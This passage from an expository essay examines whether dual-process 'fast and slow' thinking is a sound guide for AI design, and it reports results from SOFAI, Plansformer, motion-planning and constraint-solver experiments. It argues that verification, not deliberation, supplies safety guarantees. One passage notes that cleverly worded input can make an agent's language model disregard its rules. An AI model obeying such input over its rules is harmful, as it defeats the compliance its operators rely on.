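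Evans and Stanovich accept much of this, but they reply that only working memory and autonomy define the two types. Other features, such as speed, often accompany these but don't have to, so a fast Type 2 process doesn't refute their theory. They call it a fallacy to believe that fast thinking is always Type 1, that Type 1 thinking causes all biases, or that Type 2 thinking always gets the right answer. Both also co-wrote *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018), a direct reply to Melnikoff and Bargh.

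*The Insidious Number Two* (2018), the critics' rejoinder, argues that a theory cannot make a single prediction if its defining feature need not go with speed, effort, awareness or anything else. That seems too strong. Experimenters can test, for instance, whether having to remember a string of digits while reasoning impairs Type 2 thinking but not Type 1, as the theory predicts. But the defence creates a problem for engineers, because the theory's defenders no longer define it by the contrast between fast and slow, which is the part engineers borrow most often.

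### The analogy as an argument

The argument from psychology is that people do well by combining fast habits with slow checking, so machines should combine learned constraints with symbolic verification.

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar comparison for software agents. It says that employees pause before a consequential action, recall the rules and suppress an impulse that would break them, and that an agent's language model should do the same before each of its own. The paper maintains that the parallel between brain and language model is functional and more than a metaphor.

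People can slowly check their fast habits, but on Evans and Stanovich's account the slow process intervenes only some of the time. Bandara and colleagues themselves cite studies of patients with prefrontal cortex damage who could state a rule but still failed to follow it. Keeping a contaminated robot out of the hospital's kitchen requires a check that runs on every plan, which people don't have.

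The arrangement works well in most of daily life, but hospitals don't rely on it where a mistake could kill someone. Careful people still make mistakes, so hospitals give staff written checklists and have a second nurse confirm certain doses. These safeguards are outside the individual mind, and they are more like a symbolic check than System 2 is.

Even if the arrangement were ideal for people, it might not suit a machine. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which thinks the way people do, from human-level intelligence, which thinks as well as people do. Neither implies the other. People have to work through long calculations step by step because they have little working memory, but computers have different bottlenecks. In *VLSA*, for example, the "deliberate" safety layer was about 50 times faster than the "intuitive"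 learned model above it.

The argument also depends on "learned" corresponding to System 1 and "symbolic" to System 2, but designers disagree about this. The designers of SOFAI, described below, cite a language model as an example of a System 1 solver. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce an answer piece by piece and typically take between half a second and five seconds. A small specialised network can make a simple yes-or-no decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds. Both labels are reasonable, since the first is based on where an answer comes from and the second on how long it takes. But if the same program can be given either label, an engineer can't use the analogy to decide which part needs a proof. An opinion article, *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow*, says the comparison can inspire engineers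 but warns that it can also mislead regulators and users.

### SOFAI

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is probably the most developed design based on the theory. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues hoped it would be faster, more flexible and better at making decisions than a system with only one kind of solver. An early experimental report, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), thanks Kahneman for "many enlightening discussions".

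A fast solver, which relies on past experience, answers every problem first and states its confidence. A third component then decides whether to accept the answer or call a slow solver. The designers call this component metacognitive, after the psychologists' word for thinking about one's own thinking. In the version that moves around a grid, it starts by calculating

trust = min(confidence, share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no constraint)

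It considers the slow solver only if trust is no higher than a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1, or if the current run is going worse than usual. Then it checks whether there is enough time left, and whether the expected gain is worth the time. (Now and then it also makes the choice at random, so as to keep exploring.)

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten grids, each with 18 penalised cells and four penalised directions of movement. The system did not know where the penalties or the goal were, and one move in ten could go astray. The table gives averages over 500 runs per grid, for a fast solver that picked a random move a quarter of the time. Rewards closer to zero are better.

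| Solver | Reward per run | Moves per run | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −453 | 12.2 | 1.3 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −122 | 9.4 | 70 ms |

SOFAI earned a better reward than either solver and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. A little randomness helped, because the fast solver could get caught in loops when it always chose the move that looked best. Without it, SOFAI's runs grew to 16.3 moves, longer than the slow solver's.

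Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1, the most cautious setting, increased the slow solver's share of the moves from 22% to 34% and reduced the number of violated constraints per run from 1.75 to 0.94.

Calling the slow solver every time would not have ruled out violations either, because it doesn't verify anything. It imitates how people choose by shifting attention between reaching the goal quickly and avoiding penalties, using estimates of both from reinforcement learning. In another set of runs, with three penalised directions, the slow solver alone broke 0.38 constraints per run and a fast solver alone broke 7.05. With one setting, SOFAI broke only 0.09 while using the slow solver for 11% of its moves. That is an impressive result for the combination, but a low measured rate doesn't guarantee that a given run will be free of violations.

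A version of SOFAI for planning problems does check the fast solver's plans. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, the fast solver is Plansformer, a language model fine-tuned on plans, and the slow solver is one of two conventional planners, Fast Downward or LPG. A validator simulates Plansformer's plan. When the task requires a fully correct plan, SOFAI accepts Plansformer's only if it achieves every goal. Otherwise, SOFAI calls the slow planner if there is time. The test used 100 problems from each of six domains, such as stacking blocks, and gave each solver 60 seconds per problem.

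| Planner | Average time | Correct plans | Plans of optimal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.2 s | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Fast Downward | 17.1 s | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LPG | 0.7 s | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.7 s | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 s | 100% | 76.2% |

LPG, a "slow" solver, solved every problem and was more than three times as fast as the "fast" solver. The language model's contribution was shorter plans.

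The assurance comes from the validator, which doesn't fit either of Kahneman's systems. It is symbolic but quick, since simulating a ten-step plan takes ten steps, whereas finding one may mean searching through millions of possible plans. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) relies on the same difference. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and a program can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. If a language model's proposal fails, the system gives the model feedback and lets it try again. The system passes the problem to the slow solver only after a set number of failures.

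### A test in motion planning

*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, September 2026) applied the SOFAI design to robot movement. A neural network proposes a path and a program simulates it. If the path reaches the goal without a collision, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it calls a slow solver. The two slow solvers were a filter based on barrier functions and model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of movement. Yan and colleagues ran 500 simulated problems in each of six kinds of obstacle course, and scored the successful paths between 0 and 1 for length, smoothness and distance from obstacles.

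| Method | Success | Average time | Path quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 36.4% | 0.23 s | 0.60 |
| Barrier filter alone | 82.0% | 0.66 s | 0.80 |
| Network first, then barrier filter | 84.1% | 0.98 s | 0.73 |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5.71 s | 0.84 |
| Network first, then MPC | 85.1% | 4.98 s | 0.78 |

Trying the network first saved 13% of the time with MPC and added 50% with the barrier filter. A rough calculation explains the difference. If the network takes time t₁, the slow solver takes t₂ and a share p of the network's paths pass, the average time is

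t₁ + (1 − p) t₂

This is less than t₂ only if p is greater than t₁/t₂. On courses with a few large obstacles, the network took 0.11 seconds and MPC took 3.4, so the network had to succeed just over 3% of the time to be worth trying. The barrier filter took 0.12 seconds on the same courses. To be worth trying before the filter, the network would have had to succeed about 93% of the time, but by itself it succeeded 83% of the time.

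The simulated check maintained success rates, but path quality fell. The check tests only whether a path is acceptable, so the system uses a network path that passes close to an obstacle even when MPC would have found a better one. Starting MPC from the network's rejected path saved no time overall and sometimes led MPC into the same dead end.

Yan and colleagues call their two slow solvers symbolic, but both do numerical optimisation. Each failed on at least 15% of the problems. If the slow solver finds no satisfactory solution in time, a hospital robot should stand still, but their system falls back on the network's best attempt, which has already failed the check.

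### Dividing work by difficulty or by level

SOFAI's two solvers work on the same problem, and the slow one gets the cases that look too hard for the fast one. The levels of a hierarchical controller solve different problems. The hospital robot's strategic level chooses the rooms even on the easiest errand, and its operational level drives even through the worst crowd.

This matters for safety because a system that divides work by difficulty gives familiar problems less scrutiny. Suppose the hospital let SOFAI's rule decide when to check a plan against the infection rule. The planner has obeyed the infection rule in 999 of its 1,000 plans so far and is fully confident in the next one, so trust is 0.999. With the risk aversion at 0.9 and nothing unusual about the day, the next plan goes out unchecked, even if it is "isolation ward, kitchen". Skipping the check would save almost nothing, since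 it takes one table lookup per room.

HARMONIC, a framework for robots that work in teams with people, divides the work by level. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2024) assign System 2 to a strategic layer, which plans and talks to people, and System 1 to a tactical layer, which controls the robot. If the strategic layer orders the robot to pick up a screwdriver, the tactical layer finds the screwdriver, works out a path for the gripper and drives the motors. In the first demonstration, for which they report no measurements, a simulated ground vehicle and a drone searched an apartment for lost keys.

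HARMONIC is structured like the hospital robot's controller, but its layers work differently. Its strategic layer reasons with a model of 9,000 concepts and chooses by usefulness and analogy, without proving that a plan obeys a specification. Its tactical layer runs on behaviour trees, which are structured sets of conditions and actions, and gives priority to branches that protect the robot. This layer also has a dedicated controller for collision avoidance. The explicit safety rules are therefore largely in the tactical layer, which the framework calls System 1.

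GenCP, a language-model design, reverses the levels. Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues (2025) use it in *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* to write text under strict conditions, such as a sentence of exactly 82 characters. A language model suggests 50 candidates for the next piece of text, and a constraint solver removes those that can't lead to a permitted sentence. If none remain, the solver goes back and changes an earlier choice.

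Bonlarron and colleagues identify the language model with System 1 and the solver with System 2. The "slow" solver works on single words, runs the main loop, and calls the "fast" model when it needs suggestions. Each call often takes hundreds of milliseconds, so the paper measures efficiency by counting calls. In one comparison, letting a second language model preview the end of the sentence cut the calls from 456 to 359 and raised the number of sentences found from four to ten. The solver guarantees, at the lowest level of the system, that every sentence it returns meets the stated conditions.

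### Deliberation without proof

Logicians call a method of reasoning sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Human deliberation isn't sound, however slow it is. A nurse might reason that every robot leaving the isolation ward is contaminated, that this robot hasn't been there, and that it is therefore clean. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, as with the linen bag. Another minute's thought might reveal the mistake or make her more confident. A model checker that has the infection rule and the map cannot make this kind of error, although it can still have the wrong rule.

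Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they are slow in the way human deliberation is. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues count this technique, also known as chain of thought, among the methods of System 2. The extra steps often improve the answer, but a neural network produces each one, and nothing prevents a step from being wrong. Some robot models also pair two networks called System 1 and System 2. The larger one interprets the scene, and the smaller, faster one moves the robot. This division of work can be sensible, but it does not require either network to prove anything about the other.

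Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design. The agent's language model reads the rules and decides whether an action complies, but it can give different answers to the same question, and a cleverly worded input can make it disregard a rule. They conclude that rules embedded in an agent's reasoning cannot guarantee compliance. They base their case for internal deliberation on research finding that employees comply more reliably with rules they have internalized, but they concede that a language model doesn't internalize rules, since it reads them afresh each time.

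### Spending effort and forming habits

The analogy is more useful where a wrong choice wastes time but doesn't affect safety. Suppose the hospital robot has a plan that has passed the infection check and will take nine minutes. SOFAI's method of comparing the expected gain from a search with the resources it would use is a good way to decide whether the planner should spend two more seconds looking for a shorter route. If similar searches have saved 20 seconds on average, the extra search is worth it. The infection check remains compulsory whether or not the planner keeps searching.

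SOFAI also records which solver made each decision. In IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, company researcher Francesca Rossi presents this record as a way to audit a system built from many parts. It could help the hospital find out why a contaminated robot entered the kitchen, but only after the robot had entered.

People also turn deliberate skills into habits, as when they learn to read, and several of these designs do something similar. On the grids, SOFAI used the slow solver often at first and less as it gathered experience. After every 25 runs, the version described in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* replayed some recent ones with the slow solver alone. If the replays went better than the original runs, it called the slow solver more often afterward.

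Yan and colleagues retrained their network on the slow solvers' successful paths after every 100 problems. On problems not used in training, the network trained on the barrier filter's paths improved from 36.3% to 49.5% over five rounds. The one trained on paths from MPC, the better solver, improved only from 25.8% to 30.3%, and on courses with several walls in a row it fell from 12.6% to 4.4%. MPC's paths follow a route planned well ahead, and a network that reacts to its immediate surroundings can't get back to that route after a small deviation. The barrier filter makes short, local corrections, which are easier to copy.

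The hospital robot could form habits in a stricter sense by storing the plans that pass the check. The proof for the plan "isolation ward, disinfection room, kitchen" holds as long as the map and the rule stay the same, so the robot can reuse the plan without checking it again. A network trained on a thousand such plans, all of them correct, may still produce a new plan that nobody has checked. In the motion-planning test, even the improved network failed on about half of the problems, and the system needed the simulated run to identify the failures.
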